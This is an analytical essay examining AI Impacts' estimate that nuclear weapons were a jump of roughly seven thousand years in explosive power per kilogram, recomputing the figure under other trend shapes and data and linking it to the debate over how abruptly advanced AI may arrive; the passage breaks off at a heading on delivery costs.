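# Nuclear weapons as a technological discontinuity: the AI Impacts explosives case study and the AI takeoff debate

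## How AI Impacts looks for sudden jumps in technology

A technological discontinuity is an advance far larger than the past trend would predict. Nuclear weapons are a common example. Chemical explosives had improved slowly for about a thousand years when the first atomic bombs, in 1945, greatly increased the energy released per kilogram. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), by AI Impacts, measured this increase as roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined explosives and eventually 38 technological trends in all because it wanted to know whether AI will keep advancing along its past trends or leap past them. The frequency of jumps in other technologies would provide a baseline estimate of how likely a jump in AI is, which evidence specific to AI could then raise or lower.

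The question is part of a wider debate about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative effects on the world. In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker AI systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive, while an abrupt takeoff comes with little such warning. Many writers call these "slow" and "fast" takeoffs, which can mislead because the world moves faster early on in a "slow" takeoff, when weaker systems are already speeding things up. The essay that the AI safety researchers Yudkowsky and Christiano debated has a section on this headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress".

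AI Impacts argues in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that if advanced AI arrives through a large discontinuity, it is more likely to shift power sharply, to come sooner than forecasters expect and to be dangerous. Researchers should then think more about preparation and warning signs, and less about when present trends will lead to human-level AI. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area), such a jump is arguably also necessary for a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose terms on all rivals.

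### From one example to 38 trends

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, founded AI Impacts, as Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. Some of its early funding came from Elon Musk through the Future of Life Institute. In its entry for the institute's *2015 grant program*, AI Impacts said it was comparing the brain with supercomputers and searching for sudden jumps in technology.

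AI Impacts began its search for sudden jumps with very few cases. It published its explosives page on December 31, 2014. In August 2015, Katja Grace (2015), in *Introducing research bounties*, invited the public to send in more examples for cash. AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each and said it knew of two good ones, high-temperature superconductors and nuclear weapons, which it then measured as a jump of about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. It preferred jumps that took less than a year and that showed up in broad categories of technology. It guessed that another example as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500.

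Grace and her co-authors, including Rick Korzekwa and Asya Bergal, kept adding cases until 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) then brought the results together.

### Converting a jump into years

AI Impacts started with a list of about ninety suggestions. Some came from the bounty, others from questions on Facebook and Quora, and a few from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers needed a metric with usable historical data for each suggestion they investigated, and this often determined what they could study. A new cotton gin might change the pounds of cotton a worker gins in a day, the cost of ginned cotton or the number of injured workers, but old data exist for only some of these. The researchers also avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example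 of the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop.

Next, the researchers chose a past trend to extend. By default they used a straight line or an exponential curve, and they leaned toward the exponential when the choice was unclear. They took the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the relevant period rather than fitting a line through all the points. One surprising point did not change what they expected next, but after two in a row they treated the faster growth as a new trend.

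The rest is arithmetic, and the project has a toy example for it. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have actually passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a linear trend, then,

$$D = \frac{x_{new} - x_{last}}{r} - (t_{new} - t_{last}),$$

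where $x$ is the metric, $t$ the date and $r$ the yearly gain. For an exponential trend with growth rate $g$, the first term becomes $\ln(x_{new}/x_{last})/g$. Because the researchers subtract the elapsed years, a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the expected progress has a discontinuity of zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of at least 100 years large. The jump in the toy example is just under 100 years, so it counts as moderate.

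The size of a discontinuity depends on which curve is fitted to the past trend. In the toy example the choice makes little difference, because treating the 2 units a year as exponential growth of a third of a percent a year only changes the discontinuity from 95 years to about 81. The choice matters far more for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend, it was some 400 years early. But a hyperbola, which accelerates toward infinity at a finite date, fits the ship sizes of the period better, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

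Slow past progress inflates the number of years in a jump. Columbus's second voyage averaged 5.8 knots, and AI Impacts scored it as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. So a figure in the thousands can reflect an enormous leap, a long period of near-stagnation before even a modest leap, or both.

The last step is a judgment rather than a calculation because, where past data are sparse or noisy, it is unsurprising for a new point to miss the best-guess line. Grace marked as robust the discontinuities that clearly departed from an established trend. Neither Columbus's voyage nor the Eiffel Tower, a discontinuity of about 10,000 years, qualified.

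### What the researchers found

The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Event | Trend | Size in years of past progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
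| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 (payloads) |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
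| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Grace expected further checking to change many details, but said she would be surprised if this list gained or lost more than three entries.

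Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. On average, such jumps made up about 14% of the progress in a trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. They were still rare at any given moment, occurring at about one in seventy new data points, or once per thousand years of a typical trend. The 12 trends are also not independent, because some share the same jump. The pyramid counts in three measures of height and the *Great Eastern* in two measures of size, while the 1919 flight broke both the passenger record and the military one.

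A discontinuity in a broad metric can come from steady progress in one technology, and it need not surprise people who are watching that technology. Airplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not compete with ships for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The first plane to cross non-stop, in 1919, came after sixteen more years of improvement and averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, someone who had watched rocket speeds rise faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have forecast the jump that ballistic missiles produced in 1957.

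Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The superconductor temperature record, for instance, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year and then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

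The number of discontinuities varied greatly with the kind of metric. The researchers used the term "product features" for qualities of usable objects that are desirable but not the main goal, such as the size of a ship. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. Counting only large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. There were none in the three metrics that approximate the whole value of an activity, costs included. One of these was the cost-effectiveness of explosives, on which nuclear weapons brought no clear gain. Three is a small sample, and these trends were the hardest to measure, so the team may have missed jumps in them. Still, one would expect something like this if people work hardest to improve overall value and leave individual features free to change abruptly. Grace listed that idea among the questions she had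 not tested.

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. One was the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest up to 2012, the year of AlexNet, a neural network widely remembered as a breakthrough. AlexNet was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two earlier years of results. The other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out. Both trends cover narrow tasks and end before the general-purpose language models of the 2020s, so they provide little evidence about the systems people argue over today.

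### How common are jumps in general?

AI Impacts at first thought that discontinuities were rare. It judged the default chance of any particular one to be "quite low", and the arguments that AGI would be an exception to be "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The 2020 results moved Grace toward thinking that jumps are more common than she had believed, "though still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as evidence that few existed, but then the team received better suggestions and came across many jumps where it had not been looking for them.

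AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technological trends in general show large jumps. The researchers picked trends that someone thought seemed likely to contain jumps, which AI Impacts says skews the collection heavily toward large discontinuities. Even the upper bound is somewhat uncertain, since the team studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The study can establish that a deliberate search finds a fair number of large jumps, but a baseline for AI requires a sample of trends selected without regard to whether they jumped.

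The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated how often technologies have discontinuities. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably were not thinking about discontinuities, and read briefly about each. In his judgment, 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the jumps big, including nuclear weapons, which gives a rate of 24%. He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. He was not entirely happy with that test because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. For AI, he raised the chance of a large robust jump to about 30% by intuition.

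Sempere's sample is much better than AI Impacts' for this purpose, but his measurements are much worse because he calculated no trends. The discussion in the comments was mostly about how to combine the two. A member of the AI Impacts team thought that 8% was reasonable but perhaps too high. The two projects had eight technologies in common. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three as large and robust. Three in seven is more than one in three, which pushes the estimate up. But entries like aviation or robotics are whole fields, and a field of many technologies can easily contain a jump even if jumps are rare in any one technology. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle much. He also split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each.

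The team member granted that AI may be more like a broad field, in which case the higher rate would apply. But many jumps within such a field would hardly matter for safety. For example, a jump in AI's ability to diagnose cancer would be less worrying than one in its ability to predict geopolitics.

Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival digging and hindsight, one can make nearly anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter thought a better test was whether a change happened faster than the people it affected could make decisions about it. Sempere replied that he had done no such digging and had still found 12 big jumps in 50. That is a fair defense of his count, but it doesn't quite answer the objection that a smooth curve drawn decades later is little evidence of how much warning anyone had at the time.

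Sempere's question also differs from the one about takeoff. His 24% is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's history. When he cited the figure in a later discussion of AI, another participant accepted it as reasonable but noted that the dispute was about one stretch of the curve, around the point where AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence. A 5% chance of a jump on that stretch is compatible with a 24% chance overall.

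## The calculation behind seven thousand years

AI Impacts measured explosives by their relative effectiveness (RE) factor, which is the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of the explosive. TNT therefore scores 1. The military explosive PETN scores 1.66, so 0.6 kilograms of PETN can replace a kilogram of TNT.

AI Impacts took its values from an online timeline of explosives and a comparison of RE factors on Wikipedia. Only three of them matter for the result:

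| Explosive | Date | RE factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gunpowder | 800 | 0.5 |
| Hexanitrobenzene | 1942 | 1.85 |
| Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki | 1945 | 4,500 |

Grace (2015) illustrated the same history with tree stumps. If a given weight of explosive could blow up one stump in the year 800, the same weight could blow up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

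The exponential trend runs from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene. Its growth rate is

$$g = \frac{\ln(1.85/0.5)}{1942-800} \approx 0.00115,$$

or about 0.115% a year, which means one doubling every 605 years. With three years elapsed since 1942, the jump to Fat Man comes to

$$D = \frac{\ln(4500/1.85)}{g} - 3 \approx 6{,}805 - 3 = 6{,}802.$$

At the old rate, then, explosives would have matched Fat Man around the year 8747.

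Counting doublings shows where the number comes from. The best RE factor doubled 1.9 times in the 1,142 years before 1942, and then 11.2 times in one step. That step contained about six times as many doublings as the whole earlier period, and six times 1,142 years is a little under seven thousand. The result depends as much on the length of the record as on the power of the bomb. If Chinese alchemists had discovered gunpowder four centuries later, the same bomb would have produced a jump about 2,400 years smaller.

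AI Impacts' 2015 figure of about 6,000 years probably comes from the same calculation with rounder numbers. In a footnote, Grace counted fewer than two doublings in 1,100 years and then more than eleven at once. Two doublings in 1,100 years is one every 550 years, and at that rate eleven doublings take 6,050 years. *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017) still quoted the 6,000-year figure.

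### The shape of the trend

For explosives, the choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of thousands:

| Earlier trend | Size of the jump in years |
| --- | --- |
| Straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene | 3.8 million |
| Arithmetic blend of line and exponential | 1.5 million |
| Geometric blend of line and exponential | 85,000 |
| Exponential from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene | 6,802 |
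| Exponential that leaves out gunpowder | over 3,000 |
| Hyperbola from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene | about 420 |

The straight line gives millions of years because it rises by only about 0.0012 a year, and Fat Man was some 4,500 units above it. The researchers computed the two blends themselves, with a weight of 0.6 on the exponential and 0.4 on the line. An arithmetic average of a few thousand and a few million will be in the millions, while a geometric average falls between the two on a logarithmic scale. Neither blend means much as a forecast, but the gap between them is a reason to doubt the precision of the headline figure.

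Grace described the exponential as the conservative choice, in a passage that Davey quotes. It is conservative compared with a straight line, but not compared with a hyperbola like the one that fits the ship sizes of the *Great Eastern*'s day. A hyperbola through gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene reaches Fat Man's value of 4,500 just before it goes to infinity in 2365, so by that curve Fat Man was about 420 years early.

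The hyperbola also closely matches two nineteenth-century explosives. It predicts an RE factor of 1.51 for 1847, when the chemist Ascanio Sobrero reported making nitroglycerin, which scores 1.54. It predicts about 1.66 for the early 1890s, when chemists first made PETN, which scores 1.66. The exponential overshoots both, at 1.66 and 1.75. Both curves badly miss the long period in which gunpowder remained the best explosive available, and nobody has a good reason to expect explosives to follow a hyperbola. Still, on fit alone, the hyperbola has a better claim than the exponential.

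Starting the trend in 800 is also a problem because gunpowder had no serious rival until the 1840s, so the trend averages a thousand years of almost no progress with a century of organic chemistry. Leaving gunpowder out avoids this, and AI Impacts reports that the result is still over three thousand years. For example, an exponential from nitroglycerin in 1847 to hexanitrobenzene in 1942 gives about 4,000 years. The result stays high because the first modern explosives were nearly as good as the later ones.

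A harsher test is to attribute all the progress since 800 to the century of chemistry. If the best RE factor had stayed at 0.5 until 1847 and then grown steadily to 1.85 by 1942, it would have doubled about every 50 years during that growth, and the jump to Fat Man would equal about 560 years of progress at that rate.

All of these are well above the 100-year threshold for a large discontinuity. For an exponential trend to give a jump of less than 100 years, the best RE factor would have had to double about every nine years before 1942. At that rate, explosives would have gone from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene in under two decades. A hyperbolic trend starting from gunpowder in 1847 gives a jump of only 32 years, but it requires slow progress at first and rapid progress just before the war, whereas most of the actual improvement came at the beginning, with nitroglycerin.

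So it is safe to call the discontinuity large, but the figure of seven thousand years is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. It extends a trend for six times as long as the trend had lasted, and reasonable people could draw that trend in ways that change the figure more than tenfold.

### Which bomb, which explosive and which mass

AI Impacts mistakenly calls Fat Man the first nuclear weapon. The Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945 was the first nuclear explosion, and Little Boy, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, was the first nuclear weapon used in war. Fat Man followed on August 9. The Trinity device was essentially Fat Man without its outer bomb casing, so using it in the calculation instead would make little difference to the result.

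Little Boy, a different and less efficient bomb, weighed about 4.4 tons and released the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT, for an RE factor of about 3,400. Some tables list 4,000, which doesn't match those two figures. Using 3,400 in the formula gives a discontinuity of about 6,600 years.

The correction hardly affects the conclusion, but it shows how small a year of progress is on this scale. The two bombs fell three days apart, and the second released about a third more energy per kilogram. At the old rate of progress, that gain would have taken about 240 years, so it would count as a large discontinuity on its own.

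Hexanitrobenzene, the last chemical explosive in the trend, is a weaker choice. AI Impacts checked that no explosive before Fat Man had a higher RE factor, but the date of 1942 is doubtful. Chemists in Germany suggested a way to make the compound during the Second World War and intended to produce it on a semi-industrial scale, but it is much less clear that anyone had a working explosive in 1942, and a published synthesis dates from 1979. The RE factor is also uncertain, since other listings give 1.80. Light degrades hexanitrobenzene, which makes it hard to use safely, and as of 2021 no production explosive contained it.

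A cautious researcher might replace hexanitrobenzene with an explosive that armies actually used. RDX, which dates from 1898 and scores 1.60, gives a discontinuity of about 7,450 years. PETN, which is slightly stronger and older, gives about 7,150. Both results are higher than the original because a weaker final explosive lowers the rate of past progress and widens the gap to the bomb. If hexanitrobenzene doesn't belong in the data, AI Impacts has slightly understated the jump.

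Gunpowder's RE factor matters more than Fat Man's because it sets the growth rate. Doubling or halving Fat Man's RE factor changes the answer by only 605 years, the trend's doubling time. Doubling gunpowder's RE factor to 1 raises the answer to about 14,500 years, and halving it to 0.25 lowers it to about 4,400. An error of the same proportion changes the answer far more at the beginning of the trend than at the end, because the RE factor rises less than fourfold over the whole trend.

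Errors of that kind are quite possible. An explosive has no single RE factor, because the comparison with TNT depends on the task. One explosive may produce twice the shock wave of another and differ from it by a factor of four in cutting one metal and seven in cutting another. Gunpowder is especially hard to score because it burns rapidly rather than detonating. Measured by energy content, it would score higher than 0.5. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists 3 megajoules per kilogram for gunpowder and 4.6 for TNT, a ratio of 0.65. Using that ratio would raise the discontinuity to about 8,500 years.

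For nuclear weapons, the RE factor is the energy released, in tons of TNT, divided by the weight of the device in tons. Engineers' scores for chemical explosives reflect how well the explosives demolish things, so the figures for the trend and the jump don't measure quite the same property. This matters little because the gap is more than two thousandfold.

The nuclear figure is also based on the entire bomb, including its casing, while the chemical figures are based on the explosive alone. AI Impacts acknowledges this mismatch and says it modestly understates the impact of nuclear weapons. There are two ways to make the comparison fairer.

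The simpler method is to use the total weight of each bomb. The British Grand Slam, one of the heaviest conventional bombs of the war, weighed 9.9 tons and had the explosive power of about 6.5 tons of TNT, so its RE factor was 0.66. Measuring Fat Man's improvement from that figure, at the same growth rate, adds about 900 years to the estimate, which seems a modest change.

The other way is to count only the explosive material on both sides. For Fat Man this means the fissile material, the part whose atoms split. The RE factor then rises several hundredfold, into the millions, and the discontinuity comes to roughly 12,500 years. The answer doesn't quite double because the scale is logarithmic. Physics also limits how large the discontinuity could be. Grace lists about 80.6 million megajoules per kilogram for uranium used completely, 17.5 million times the figure for TNT, so a weapon made only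 of uranium, with every atom split, would have been a jump of about 14,000 years.

### Is the jump robust?

It is questionable whether explosives had the established trend that AI Impacts requires for this label. AI Impacts had five earlier data points but calculated the growth rate from only the first and last. It says that it left out many improvements between 800 and 1942 and didn't look for earlier discontinuities. Nitroglycerin might well have been one, since it scored 1.54, about three times as high as gunpowder, after a millennium of little progress.

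AI Impacts argues that the missing data would matter only if it suggested a different trend, which it considers unlikely because early explosives all have similar RE factors, around 1 to 3. That range is a little off, since its own trend runs from 0.5 to 1.85, but the argument holds up. More data would change the path between gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene, but it would not add a chemical explosive with an RE factor of 50, let alone 4,500.

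The "robust" label is therefore deserved, more because every earlier explosive fell within a narrow range than because of the trend. Columbus's second voyage, which did not get the label, was compared against even fewer past records. His ships were less than twice as fast as the previous figure, so a slightly different guess about medieval sailing speeds could make the result unsurprising. No plausible revision of the history of gunpowder could make a 2,400-fold increase unsurprising. The researchers used much the same reasoning for the intercontinental ballistic missile, which they counted as robust despite the lack of a clear trend because the jump was so large compared with any plausible trend.

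The result also holds if the jump wasn't instantaneous. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) counts from the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. If explosives had improved gradually over that period, each year's progress would still have equaled about a thousand years of progress at the historical rate.

Progress did not return to the old rate afterward. By 1960, according to Grace, the best explosive was 5 million times as potent as TNT. The best RE factor had doubled another ten times in fifteen years, or about once every eighteen months instead of once every six centuries. At the old rate, those ten doublings would have taken about 6,100 years.

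## Why explosive power jumped and cost did not

Chemical explosives get their energy from rearranging the bonds between atoms, and nuclear weapons get theirs from splitting the atoms' nuclei. Grace thinks this difference is the main reason for the jump. Her table of energy per unit of mass, which she abridged from Wikipedia, contains two clusters with almost nothing between them. These entries show the pattern:

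| Material | Type of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Gasoline | Chemical | 44.4 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Nuclear decay | 583,529 |
| Uranium | Nuclear fission | 80,620,000 |

Tritium, the nuclear entry with the least energy per kilogram, has about 4,100 times as much as hydrogen, the chemical entry with the most. The gap is wider for explosives, because they have to carry their own oxygen, while fuels like hydrogen and gasoline take it from the air, and because tritium decays over years, too slowly to power a bomb. Christiano likewise argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that there are only a few kinds of potential energy, each with its own typical density, and that the step from chemical to nuclear is huge.

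But the gap can't be the whole explanation, because Fat Man released about 20,000 megajoules per kilogram of bomb, in the middle of the supposedly empty range. It fell short of the theoretical limit for uranium by a factor of about 4,000 because much of a bomb's weight is not fissile material and much of the fissile material never splits. It isn't obvious why the first bomb could not have fallen short by a factor of several million, which would have put its energy per kilogram near TNT's.

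Grace points out that new technologies often start out only slightly better than the ones they replace. Jet-propelled cars seem capable of far higher speeds than piston-engined ones, but the first jet cars to take the speed record were only slightly faster. They then improved at a faster rate. She suggests that people introduce a new method as soon as it works at all, rather than waiting until it works well.

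Grace explains why bombs were different by pointing to critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction under given conditions. A splitting nucleus releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, but if the piece of material is too small, so many neutrons escape that the reaction dies out. Grace concludes that even if people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones. The AI Impacts case study puts less weight on the chain reaction and attributes the jump to the energy gap. The two accounts are compatible, since the energy gap makes a large jump possible and the critical mass threshold makes it hard to cross that gap in small steps.

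### Could the first bomb have been feeble?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in the comments on Grace's post that engineers can make nuclear weapons almost arbitrarily weak. The Davy Crockett, an American battlefield weapon of the 1960s, had the force of only 10 or 20 tons of TNT. Gwern also mentioned a suspected North Korean test so small that it could have been a failed nuclear explosion or a tunnel full of ordinary explosives. Another commenter replied that Grace had meant energy per unit of mass, and that the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons by that measure.

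The reply is right about the Davy Crockett. Its projectile weighed 34 kilograms, so a yield of 20 tons gives it an RE factor of about 590. If it had been the first nuclear weapon, in 1945, the formula that gives nearly 7,000 years for Fat Man would have given about 5,000 years for the 20-ton version and about 4,400 for the 10-ton version.

However, the Davy Crockett had a high yield per kilogram because engineers had spent more than a decade making nuclear weapons lighter. A weak bomb in 1945 would probably have been heavy. A device that weighed as much as Fat Man, about 4.7 tons, and yielded 10 tons of TNT would have had an RE factor of about 2.1, barely ahead of the best chemical explosive. A nuclear weapon that is no great advance per kilogram is therefore physically possible, so why did nobody build one first? The same commenter suggested that the answer depends on how the difficulty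 of making a weapon changes with its size. If a weak weapon costs as much to make as a strong one, there is little reason to build it.

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) found that the first version of a new technology almost always has little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception he knew of. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials. Korzekwa thinks that without those constraints, its scientists would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

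A commenter on the post disagreed strongly, arguing that getting enough fissile material was the hardest part of the work, so a weaker test device would have saved nothing. The commenter added that it later took a great deal of research to bring yields down to near those of conventional bombs. Korzekwa answered that the less useful device would have been much larger and heavier rather than much weaker. The commenter replied that Little Boy was already the crude, inefficient prototype, and it still far outclassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa conceded that this was a fair point, but said that Little Boy contained something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was a very strong reason not to proceed by trial and error. The laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large, and the first useful laser was about as simple as Little Boy, but the first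 laser didn't have to be good because another attempt cost very little.

The billion dollars is about right as the cost of the whole enrichment effort. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the government had spent $1.19 billion by the end of 1945 at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched the uranium. Most of that paid for plants that could keep enriching uranium, so replacing the uranium in Little Boy would have cost much less than a billion dollars. But it would have taken time, which was also scarce in 1945.

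The laser comparison also holds up, with some reservations. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* found that lasers caused no substantial discontinuity. The best lasers now produce light 16 orders of magnitude more intense than the brightest earlier source, but intensity got there by doubling about every four months for the first fifteen years. So a new physical principle with an enormous advantage can arrive gradually if a poor first version is worth building.

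The comparison with the laser has two limitations. First, light intensity was already rising faster before the laser. The argon flash, a bright explosive-driven light that the Manhattan Project developed for high-speed photography, put light intensity about a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in 1943, and the researchers measured lasers against the faster trend that followed. Second, hardly anyone was asking for more intense light. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, remarked that people could have built one by about 1930. The laser and the bomb therefore differed in both the cost of another attempt and how badly anyone needed them, and a single comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

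### What the war and the money explain

Most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were plausible until about 1939, the year after the discovery of fission. The United States then spent $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project through 1945. (Grace's post has $19 billion, but her estimate of about 1% of the country's 1943 GDP matches the smaller figure.) An obvious alternative explanation for the jump is that a government suddenly spent so much on explosives.

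The money seems to have been spent mainly on speed. Grace notes that about half of it went to enriching uranium by several methods in parallel. The Brookings figures are consistent with this, with the three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge taking 53% of the total. A government in less of a hurry could have tried one method at a time. Other countries' later nuclear programs cost much less. A slower American program would have produced its first bomb later, but there is little reason to think the bomb would have been thousands of times weaker.

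Heavy spending on conventional weapons had no comparable effect. From 1942 to 1945 the United States spent $31.5 billion on bombs, mines and grenades, compared with $20 billion on the Manhattan Project, both in 1996 dollars. Most of the conventional money bought weapons rather than research, so it isn't a fair test of what research could do. But none of the explosives it bought was much more than twice as powerful as TNT by weight, and chemistry left little room for improvement.

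The size of the jump may also have influenced the size of the budget. Grace compares the bomb to toothpaste. Someone who can only buy toothpaste by the bucket will probably buy a bucket and get a good deal, but the bucket is a bad deal if small tubes are on sale. Since no one could buy a small nuclear weapon, the sensible amount to spend was either nothing or a great deal. She also suggests that the war made the United States willing to pay more to get the bomb sooner, until the bomb was no better value than older weapons. All of these accounts leave it a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history. Grace calls her explanations speculative, but it is fairly clear that the bomb came within seven years of the discovery because of the war, and that its physics made it thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

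Energy per kilogram is unusually important in war. Christiano observes that nuclear power does not seem to have been a major discontinuity, although reactors exploit the same energy gap. A power station stays in one place, so its owner cares about the cost of the electricity and hardly at all about the weight of the fuel.

### Dollars per ton of TNT

The equivalent question for explosives is how much energy a dollar buys. AI Impacts estimated this cost-effectiveness in 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent, so a lower figure is better:

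| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate | $5,600 | $1.18 a pound × 2,000 pounds ÷ its RE factor of 0.42 |
| TNT | $10,400 | $5.20 a pound × 2,000 pounds |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 | $335 million ÷ 20,000 tons |
| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 | $20 billion ÷ 9 bombs of 20,000 tons |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 | $60 billion ÷ 3,000 weapons of 50,000 tons |

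The marginal cost is the cost of building one more bomb once the factories exist. The average cost spreads the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. Many conventional bombs of the war contained a mixture of TNT and ammonium nitrate, so the conventional cost to compare against lies somewhere between $5,600 and $10,400. The atomic bombs were not cheaper by either measure. The cheap weapons in the last row came much later, and some of them may be refurbished rather than new.

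These figures are uncertain, especially the price of an atomic bomb, which comes from an anecdote about the Nagasaki mission. Just before takeoff, Admiral Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney said about $25 million, and Purnell told him to get their money's worth. AI Impacts converted this to $335 million in 2014 dollars. It is unclear what the $25 million included, and other estimates circulated. One analysis from soon after the war put the unit cost at around $1 million, less than the price of two B-17 bombers. That would be about $670 per ton in 2014 dollars, a fifteenth of the price of TNT, and would reverse the conclusion that cost did not jump.

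The prices for chemical explosives come from a congressional hearing on a 1918 spending bill, where a speaker gave the price of TNT as 44 cents a pound and that of ammonium nitrate as 10 to 15.5 cents. AI Impacts treated these as 1920 prices, but American consumer prices rose by about a third between 1918 and 1920. With the right date, TNT would cost nearly $14,000 per ton in 2014 dollars, not far below the marginal cost of the bomb. For ammonium nitrate, AI Impacts used the bottom of the range. The top gives about $8,700 even without correcting the date.

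Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, reports a closer match in cost, with $25 million for a bomb and $21 million for the equivalent TNT. The post describes the bomb as a 200-kiloton weapon, which must be a slip for 20 kilotons. At 44 cents a pound, 20 kilotons of TNT comes to about $21 million if one converts 1918 prices to 1945 dollars. The comparison is therefore sound given the TNT price it uses, and most of the difference between the post and the case study comes from the date of that price.

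The average cost is probably too low, because AI Impacts took its $20 billion total from Brookings, which uses 1996 dollars rather than 2014 dollars. AI Impacts also quotes a total of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which would raise the average to about $144,000 per ton. Brookings counts only the four devices that existed by August 1945, at $5 billion each.

A more basic problem is that the nuclear figures are for finished weapons, while the conventional ones are for the explosive filling alone. Casings, fuzes and assembly could easily have cost more than the filling, and including them might make the atomic bomb equal or better on marginal cost. AI Impacts also lacks a long series of explosive prices, so it can't establish the earlier trend or calculate a discontinuity from it. It calls its evidence weak and appropriately concludes only that there was no clear gain. The figures are compatible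 with a moderate improvement, but not with one anywhere near 2,400-fold unless the price of the bomb is wildly wrong.

### Adding the cost of delivery

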